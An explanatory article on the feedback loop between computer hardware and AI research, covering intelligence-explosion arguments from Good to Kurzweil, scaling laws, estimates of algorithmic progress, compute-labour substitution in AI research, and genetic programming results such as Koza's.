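# How computer hardware and AI research speed each other up

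## What is the feedback loop between hardware and AI research?

Faster and cheaper chips let artificial intelligence (AI) researchers test more ideas and train larger systems. The engineers who design computers increasingly use AI, and the better AI that results from this research can help them design the next chips. This is a positive feedback loop, in which an increase in one quantity affects others in ways that increase the first further. Since the early 1960s, several writers have argued that such a loop could carry machines quickly past human ability. Others accept that the loop exists but doubt that it is strong or fast enough to change much. The dispute matters most for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people.

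### The chain of links

Compute is the quantity of calculation available or used. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP each second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. A laboratory that doubles its budget can buy twice as many chips, so compute can grow even if price-performance stays the same.

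Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that give the same AI performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. Its gains multiply with those from hardware. If the price of a calculation halves and a new training method needs half as many calculations, a given result costs a quarter as much.

With these terms the loop looks as follows.

| Link | How it works | Does it act today? |
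|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compute → more experiments and wider search | A fixed budget pays for more trial runs, and for methods that test very large numbers of candidate designs | Yes |
| More experiments → better algorithms | Researchers find out which ideas work and build on those | Yes, at a pace that also depends on people's ideas and judgement |
| Better algorithms → more capable AI | The same compute yields a stronger system | Yes |
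| More capable AI → better chip designs | AI does parts of the layout, checking and programming of chips | In part, as a tool in engineers' hands |
| Better chip designs → cheaper compute | Factories make chips that do more calculations per dollar | Yes, after the delay of manufacture |

Cheaper compute also makes AI more capable directly when a developer uses it to train a larger system with existing methods.

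Engineers were using computers to design chips before modern AI existed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. Later designers chose some high-level parameters, and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. AI has begun to help with AI research more recently. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, noted in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that researchers were increasingly using AI in their own work, and that AI systems already beat human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour time limit.

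All the links therefore act to some degree while people still do the research, but the strength of the whole loop depends largely on whether AI replaces human researchers or only assists them. An engineer who spends 40% of her time writing code becomes 1.25 times as productive with a tool that halves her coding time. A perfect tool, which eliminates coding time, makes her 1.67 times as productive. Further improvements to the tool can't help her, because she still has to do the other 60% of the job. If AI could do the entire job, this limit would disappear. More compute would then in effect mean more researchers, so the loop's output would become its main input.

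### Better chips, better software and more factories

Writers often mean different things by "the loop". In the hardware loop, AI improves chips, and better chips help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI improves AI methods while the hardware stays the same. AI could also help build and run more chip factories, which would increase the world's supply of compute even if chip designs did not improve.

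Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies intelligence explosions by how many of these processes they would need. An intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI does the work of improving AI. A software explosion needs AI to improve only software, an "AI-technology" explosion needs it to improve chip technology too, and a "full-stack" explosion needs it to improve chip production as well. Forethought stresses that the last two types could happen even if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, since the wider loops contain the software loop and add to it. Those wider loops should also be slower, because building a chip factory takes much longer than changing a training method, which a programmer can do in an afternoon.

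### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on hardware

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short essay by the British statistician I. J. Good, already describes most of the feedback loop. Good wrote that better computers and better programming techniques were both greatly accelerating AI work, and that the programming techniques contributed more. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, educate it, teach it how it was made, and "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine". "More economical" and "larger" correspond to better price-performance and more compute. At that stage, Good expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before it. He guessed this would happen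 in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it.

The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also wrote, as quoted on organism.earth, that computers would probably pulse about a million times faster than the brain, but that the machine would still likely have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out an enormous number of operations at once. The argument gives a reason to expect that each machine could improve on the last, but whether this would lead to an explosion depends on how large each improvement would be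 and how long each new design would take, which the argument doesn't establish.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) observed that computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely on that basis, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought hardware would have to become substantially more powerful than the brain first, because writing the software would probably involve many false starts.

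Vinge also described how the loop might fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the time could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. In that scenario, the hardware trend depends on automated design keeping up, so forecasters cannot predict when AI will arrive just by extending the trend.

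Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors an inexpensive chip can hold doubles about every two years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) instead tracked calculations per second per unit of cost, which also captures gains from better computer design. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that this measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributed this acceleration to a feedback loop in which people use each generation of computers to design the next one more quickly. He called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the design of the brain, using scanning technology that he thought would also improve exponentially.

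### Why positive feedback need not run away

Kurzweil put his explanation into equations, and they are a good place to see what a feedback loop does and does not imply. In Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), V is computing power per unit of cost and W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better machines, so V is proportional to W. Better machines speed up the growth of knowledge, so the rate at which W grows is proportional to V. Putting the two together, with k as a constant, gives

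dW/dt = kW, and so W = W₀e^(kt).

Each variable drives the other here, without any friction or delay, and the outcome is ordinary exponential growth. The doubling time never changes.

Kurzweil's data seemed to show shortening doubling times, so he added a quantity, N, for the resources that society spends on computing, and let it grow exponentially. Knowledge then follows a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The acceleration in this version comes from the growth in spending. The 2001 essay counts that spending as a second feedback, on the grounds that more cost-effective computing attracts more of it, but in the equations N rises with time regardless of V and W.

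The same appendix considers the more general rule dW/dt = W^a. When the exponent a is greater than 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thought the historical trends fit the double exponential. The general rule implies that each doubling of W takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. If a is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. If a is 1, they all take equally long. If a is ½, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing in percentage terms even though existing knowledge still helps produce more. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

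The forum essay *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway in an AI's self-improvement) models the speed of self-improvement as the amount of hardware the AI has multiplied by how easy the next improvement is to find. Doubling the hardware doubles the speed, provided that the AI can divide the search for improvements perfectly among its processors. If improvements have meanwhile become half as easy to find, the speed stays the same.

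On the other side, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considers seven possible bottlenecks and argues that they are unlikely to matter much. They include economic growth, investment, the time that experiments take, and the gap between the hardware an AI needs and the hardware that exists. Several of them have no counterpart in Kurzweil's basic equations, which assume that knowledge turns into working computers at once. A forecaster who thinks that factories or experiments limit the speed of progress would reject that assumption before arguing about exponents.

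### From one trend to several variables

Kurzweil's long curve can also lead readers to assume that when two trends rise together, one causes the other. Suppose that price-performance doubles every two years and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every year. If both start at 1, efficiency will always equal the square of price-performance, and a graph of one against the other will show a perfect fit. The fit would be just as good if faster chips had produced the better algorithms, if growing research budgets had paid for both, or if the two were unrelated. To tell these explanations apart, we need cases where one quantity changes and the other might not follow, such as research groups working on the same problem with different amounts of compute, or a period when chips stopped improving.

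Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) argued in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that trend extrapolation breaks easily when circumstances change, and that detailed stories about the future tempt even experts into overconfidence. They noted that Kurzweil gave ranges of dates without attaching probabilities to them. Their alternative was The Uncertain Future, a web application in which users entered their own beliefs as probability distributions. Its questions included how long Moore's law would last, how much computation a model of the brain would require, and how likely a nuclear war or similar disruption was. The program combined the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a network of variables in which the chance that one changes at any moment depends on the current state of the variables that feed into it.

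Many users found that they had assigned less than half of their total probability to the future they had thought of as the main one. For example, a forecaster might be 70% sure that hardware will keep improving, 70% sure that the improvement will suffice for AI, and 70% sure that no catastrophe will intervene. If the three are independent, the forecaster should be only about 34% sure of all of them together.

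That last condition was the model's weakness. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that the program treated a user's uncertainties about the different variables as independent, although they are not. For example, if a working copy of a brain turned out to require reproducing every neuron, estimates of both the hardware and the brain-scanning technology needed would go up.

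The model also largely leaves out the second half of the loop, in which AI speeds up chip design. Its opening page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the question into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, how a catastrophe would change that date, and how "brain-boosting methods" would change it by speeding up research. In the last part, the speedup comes from smarter people. None of the four parts covers how much AI short of human level might speed up chip design.

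Anna Salamon, who had worked on The Uncertain Future, returned to the subject with Luke Muehlhauser in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They treated more hardware as one of several things that could accelerate AI research, alongside better algorithms and larger datasets, and did not assume that hardware trends determine software progress. This claim is weaker than Kurzweil's and easier to defend, but it requires an explanation of how additional computing power leads to better methods. Miles Brundage's 2015 account of hardware and software progress addresses this question.

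## How does more computing power speed the search for better algorithms?

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) described four connections between hardware and software progress. Faster processors let researchers train larger neural networks on larger datasets, so the same algorithm performs better. Software that splits one training job among many machines makes larger amounts of hardware useful. Faster hardware and more efficient algorithms can each shorten the time a system needs for a task. Better hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time. Brundage saw the AI community as searching for algorithms that do more with each unit of hardware. In this view, cheaper compute speeds up that search and also improves the systems people already know how to build.

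Brundage offered these connections as building blocks for a model and left most of the measurement to later work. He quoted a 2013 study by Katja Grace, who examined several fields and found that algorithmic progress had contributed about 50–100% as much to performance as hardware progress had. For example, if hardware had doubled performance ten times in some field, better algorithms would have doubled it another five to ten times. The comparison doesn't show how many of those algorithms researchers would have found on slower machines, which is what the hardware loop depends on.

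Extra compute speeds up research on algorithms in two ways. A laboratory with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many trials of new ideas, and it can discover ideas that do little for small models but help large ones a great deal. It can also train its existing design for longer, which produces a better system without teaching the laboratory anything new about algorithms.

### What a research budget buys

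Suppose a laboratory has $100 million a year for experiments. A full-scale run uses as much compute as training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) and costs $10 million. A small trial uses a ten-thousandth as much compute and costs $1,000. Compute then becomes ten times cheaper, while training a frontier model comes to require ten times as much of it.

| | Before | After |
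|---|---|---|
| Cost of a full-scale run | $10 million | $10 million |
| Full-scale runs the budget buys | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a small trial of fixed size | $1,000 | $100 |
| Small trials the budget buys | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Size of a small trial relative to the frontier | 1/10,000 | 1/100,000 |

The laboratory can run ten times as many small trials but only the same number of full-scale ones, and each small trial resembles a frontier model less than before. If the researchers keep trials at a ten-thousandth of frontier scale, each trial costs $1,000 again and the budget buys 100,000 of them, as it did at the start. In this example, cheaper hardware speeds up research only if trials of a fixed size stay informative as frontier models grow.

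Ten times as many informative trials would bring less than ten times the progress. Suppose the gains from new ideas follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1%, and a laboratory can adopt only the best idea it finds. The best of 100 ideas will then give an average gain of about 5.2%, and the best of 1,000 about 7.5%. A laboratory that can combine many ideas will do better, but teams working at the same time also duplicate one another's work. Growth models of research often account for this duplication by raising research effort to a power below 1.

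Laboratories spend most of their research compute on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. "Experiments" here means all training that did not directly affect the weights (the numbers a model learns) of a public product. The paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. These ratios suggest that developers think experiments are worth a great deal of compute, but they don't show how large the experiments were. The 90% could have gone to a few large models that were abandoned or to a hundred thousand small tests.

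### When small trials predict large ones

A neural network's loss measures its prediction error. Over a wide range of sizes, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the compute used. Researchers call this a scaling law. This part of the loss can be written as aC^(−α) for an old method and bC^(−β) for a new one, where C is compute and a, b, α and β are constants.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one needs only C/f(C) to match it. Setting the two losses equal gives

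f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out of the formula. The new method then saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a small trial correctly predicts the saving in a large run. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with scale. For example, if α = 0.075 and β = 0.1, f grows as C^0.25. A method that is half as efficient as its rival at 10^16 FLOP will then be five times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and fifty times as efficient at 10^24, but a researcher who tested it only at 10^16 FLOP would reject it.

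Trials at several small sizes can show that the exponents differ, but extrapolation magnifies any error. If f really grows as C^0.25 and the researcher measures C^0.20, a prediction for runs 10,000 times larger will be too low by a factor of about 1.6, and a prediction for runs 100 million times larger by a factor of about 2.5.

Small trials have misled the field at least once. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws which implied that developers with more compute should mostly make their models larger and increase the training data more slowly. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 exponents partly to the small size of the models in those trials. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two recipes are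 similarly efficient within the range that Kaplan's group tested, but that the gap widens beyond it. At the compute levels of 2023, Chinchilla scaling reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Developers gained that much only if they had followed the earlier recipe before they switched, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they had.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

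Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, training a network to do as well on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, took 44 times less compute. Hardware following Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same years. The two gains multiply, so together they would make training to that level about 480 times cheaper.

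According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), estimates of algorithmic progress like Hernandez and Brown's can vary about tenfold between an easy and a difficult performance threshold. Extra compute soon lets even old designs reach an easy threshold, so the newer designs seem to add little.

Later writers rely heavily on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and co-authors. Its main result, as summarised in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months) across 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

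Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to escape the dependence on a single test. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, go out of date quickly because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho's team fitted one statistical model to 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which placed the abilities of the models and the difficulty of the tests on a common scale. They then related a model's capability score S to its training compute F:

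S = k log F + b.

Here k is the increase in capability from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. The team estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, because models in the same generation share data and training methods. They attributed any gains in capability that did not come from compute to algorithmic progress. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

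The estimate is very uncertain. The first LLaMA generation implies a factor of 5 a year, LLaMA 2 a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Each value of k is based on only four models. LLaMA 3.1 gave an unusually low k, which reduces the share of the improvement attributed to compute and increases the share attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low value and trusted it less than the others. They also assumed that algorithmic progress is the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

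| Source | What it measures | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training for a fixed image-recognition score, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, as summarised by Tadepalli | Training for fixed language-model performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training for a fixed capability score, among the most capable models | 6× (1–50×) |
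| Ho and colleagues | The same, among models with the best algorithms of their time | 9× (3–40×) |
| Tadepalli, from a study of prices | Running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) |

Cunningham and colleagues list two more estimates, 3.5× and 10× a year, for the whole process of making a model. The 2.7× figure covers only pretraining, the main phase in which a language model learns to predict text, so it leaves out later improvements such as training models to reason at length. The estimates therefore differ partly because the studies count different things, and partly because developers have published little about their models' training compute since 2024.

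Even the lower figures are fast by the standards of other software. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms in general, covering several decades. On very large problems, nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved, and about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency.

### Gains that appear only in larger models

All these estimates measure progress over time. Gundlach and colleagues asked which inventions produced that progress, and whether they also work in small models. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. These components included the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, and the method of telling the network each word's position in a sentence. Most of the newer versions reduced the computing power needed by less than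 a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to a factor of 21.7 over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type of network that Transformers replaced. The measured total was only 7.9, because the improvements partly overlapped.

The team then added other studies' estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. The total gain was still less than 100-fold, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* implied a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

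Scale explains much of the gap. When the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A modern Transformer had almost the same scaling exponent as one with the original 2017 components, so most of the later refinements seem to help equally at every size. For a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the researchers extrapolated efficiency gains of 352× from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7× from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6× from all the changes that work at any scale. Together these give a gain of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose benefits depend on compute, account for 88% of the total.

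For someone training at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period.

If these results hold, hardware contributes to algorithmic progress even when researchers have no new ideas, because more compute increases the benefit of ideas they already have. The measured rate of progress then also depends on the baseline. If developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts design with more and more compute, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2.

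The main weakness is how far the results are extrapolated. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, or adjustable weights, which is tiny by 2023 standards. When the researchers varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers could shift considerably. AI researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The experiments did not test new datasets, and the study stops at 2023.

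*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by contrast, found little evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale. When Ho and co-authors allowed scaling exponents to change over time in their statistical fits, those changes contributed very little. But their evidence came from published models, in which newer methods and larger training runs usually arrived together, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically. The controlled experiments avoid that problem but use very small models. More recent work has mostly supported the experiments' findings. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for example, treats scale-dependent progress as a rise in the scaling exponent, which gives a larger multiplier to models with more compute.

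Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for AI capability. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling either one doubles capability. An extreme alternative is min(A, T) × T, in which algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. Under this formula, AI that invented better algorithms on fixed hardware would soon have to wait for more chips.

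They also offer a less pessimistic reading of the same history. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they knew compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the existing scale, so they might need new hardware less than the past record suggests.

### Can more researchers make up for missing compute?

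Researchers can save compute by putting more thought into their experiments. They can drop weak ideas before testing them, design trials that test several ideas at once, and learn to predict how large models will perform from small ones. But they still need some compute to test their ideas. How far labour can replace compute is very important for the software loop, in which AI could supply far more research labour while the stock of chips stays the same.

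Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is the effective amount of research, K is research compute, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

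Suppose that the inputs have equal weight, both start at 1, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour (σ) is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are. They are substitutes if σ is above 1, so more researchers can make up for limited compute.

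Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). The data consisted of 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, with headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and estimates of compute. They checked how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They found σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

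Their other version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a firm could run near the frontier:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute).

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale, x is 1,000. The same issue arose in the budget example above, where falling prices did not allow any more full-scale runs because the models had grown. Whitfill and Wu found σ = −0.10 when they used near-frontier experiments as the input. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

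The same spending pattern can suggest that compute and researchers are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on how compute is priced. Over the decade, wages fell as a share of research costs while compute's share rose. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms spend a larger share on an input that is getting cheaper when it can substitute for the other. But the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and firms spend a larger share on an input that is getting more expensive when they can't manage without it.

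The raw-compute version ignores the growth of the models that researchers are trying to improve. Whitfill and Wu point out that if this version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. The raw-compute estimate is also somewhat sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, with another way of calculating the price of compute.

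The estimate from the frontier-experiments version stayed near or below zero in all their checks, but it depends on an assumption about research compute. No firm publishes its research compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every firm and year, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the equation fits so closely. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, a ratio 27 times as high as the one Whitfill and Wu used. The studies may classify some training differently, and an error in the ratio would not affect the result if it were the same for every firm and year. But with so much disagreement about one firm in one year, there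 is little support for assuming that the ratio held steady across four firms and a decade.

Both versions have other weaknesses. The headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and salary websites. Firms that became more productive for other reasons might also have changed their wages and compute at the same time. The data come from years when people did nearly all the research, so even a good estimate of σ for that period might not hold if AI multiplied research labour a thousandfold.

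Forethought gives a reason to expect compute to limit progress less than the frontier-experiments version suggests. Better algorithms have made training more efficient, so they also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and a laboratory with fixed hardware could run more and more experiments. But Whitfill and Wu observe that a more efficient algorithm improves research runs and frontier runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same if developers use every efficiency gain to train more capable models. Forethought's reply works if researchers can learn enough from experiments at a fixed level of capability, but not if each new generation of models raises questions that only models of that generation can answer. AI could also raise x, which Whitfill and Wu treat as constant, by becoming better than people at extrapolating from small trials.

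AI researchers also run on chips, so unless a laboratory has spare ones, each chip that runs an AI programmer is unavailable for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but they found no data on how large that share had become.

### Measuring the trade-off directly

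The 2026 papers have not settled the value of σ. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes these figures from earlier economic models instead of estimating them from AI laboratory data. In Tadepalli's model, σ also describes a different trade-off, which is how well one research task can replace another. The model includes compute for running AI researchers but not for experiments, an omission that Tadepalli acknowledges as critical.

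Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive. They suggest using laboratories' spending to estimate how small changes in inputs affect research. If a firm minimises its costs, the share of its spending that goes to an input equals the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share applied to research as a whole, 10% more researchers with the same compute would produce about 3% more research.

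Spending shares alone aren't enough to predict the effect of a very large change. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research spending and the amount of labour then grows 100-fold. The effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Research output rises by a factor of 1.5 if σ is 0.5, by 4.6 if σ is 1 and by 16 if σ is 2, even though the initial spending shares are the same in all three cases.

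The best evidence would come from a randomised experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. That would be expensive with human staff, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A survey would be cheaper still. Managers would estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a great deal, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of chips would hold back even a very large workforce of AI researchers.

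## What do genetic algorithms and other search-heavy methods gain from faster hardware?

In most AI research, people think of the ideas and use computers to test them. In genetic algorithms and other search-heavy methods, people write a test, and a program generates thousands or millions of candidate designs and keeps the ones that score well. With more compute, the same number of researchers can test more designs. Whether the designs get much better depends largely on how well the test guides the search.

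### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. An engineer might use one to design an electronic filter.

1. The engineer chooses a code in which a string of symbols describes each possible circuit, including its components, their values and how they connect.
2. The program creates a population of random strings. A simulator or a physical test gives each circuit a score, called its fitness.
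3. The program picks parents, favouring the circuits with the highest scores.
4. It cuts the strings of two parents and joins a piece of one to a piece of the other. This step is called crossover.
5. It makes a few random changes, or mutations, to the new strings.
6. The new strings become the next generation, and the program returns to the scoring step.

A genetic algorithm's total computing time is roughly N × G × c, where N is the population size, G is the number of generations and c is the time each evaluation takes. A population of 500 over 200 generations needs 100,000 evaluations. If each one takes a minute on one processor, the run takes about 69 days.

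| Machine | Time for the whole run |
|---|---|
| One processor | 69 days |
| One processor, 100 times as fast | 17 hours |
| 500 of the original processors | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 50,000 of the original processors | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 500 processors, each 100 times as fast | 2 minutes |

Each generation has to finish before the next can begin, so processors beyond the first 500 don't shorten this run unless the engineer can also split up the individual simulations. The engineer could instead use the extra processors to run 100 separate searches or one search with a population of 50,000, or use a hundredfold gain to run a more detailed simulator in the same 69 days.

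How much a search gains from extra evaluations depends on how it scores candidates. Suppose the right design is one particular string of 100 bits. If the score is the number of correct bits, a program can flip each bit in turn, keep the flips that help, and finish within 101 evaluations. If the score only distinguishes the right string from all the others, the program has no guidance and may have to try all 2^100, or about 10^30, strings. In that case, a machine 100 times as fast could search strings only six or seven bits longer in the same time.

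### Koza's five computers

The best record of what faster hardware did for these methods comes from John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford. Koza developed genetic programming, in which the strings are computer programs or instructions for building something. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results from many research groups that met at least one of eight criteria for matching human work, such as duplicating a patented invention or equalling a published scientific result. Koza's group produced 28 of them by 2002, on a series of five computers. The table gives the computers' speeds in petacycles (10^15 processor cycles).

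| Computer | Years of use | Petacycles a day | Human-competitive results | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64-node transputer machine | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | Problems unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec machine | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | Inventions patented in the 20th century |
| 70-node Alpha machine | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | Circuits, including their physical layout |
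| 1,000-node Pentium II machine | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 | Six inventions patented in 2000 and 2001 |

The last computer Koza's group used was 13,900 times as fast as the first. The group then ran it for 28.8 days instead of the usual 3.4. The longer run produced two new inventions, both concerning controllers that regulate machinery, and the group received a patent for them.

Koza concluded that genetic programming can take advantage of exponential growth in computing power. This may be because intricate designs in his runs had to build up over many generations. The best design in the first, random generation usually had only one or a few working parts, because a random arrangement of many parts almost never works.

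The record is still only a correlation, as Koza acknowledged when he warned that cycles on different machines are hard to compare. The number of results did not rise steadily, and the group was improving its methods throughout. In *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners*, a review of a yearly prize for such results, Kannappan, Spector and colleagues attribute the growing complexity of the problems solved to better techniques. Most of the speed-up came from using many processors rather than faster ones. Dividing the last machine's total by its 1,000 nodes shows that each node ran only about 14 times as many cycles as the first computer. Koza could afford that many nodes partly because processors had become cheap.

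Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built Invention Machine* (2006) reported that individual inventions still took between a day and a month to evolve, and that the electricity bill was more than $3,000 a month. Koza calculated that an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later if computers kept doubling in capacity every 18 months. He also noted that for most of the 76 results, the simulators used more computer time than the genetic algorithm.

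### Circuits, antennas and an artificial brain

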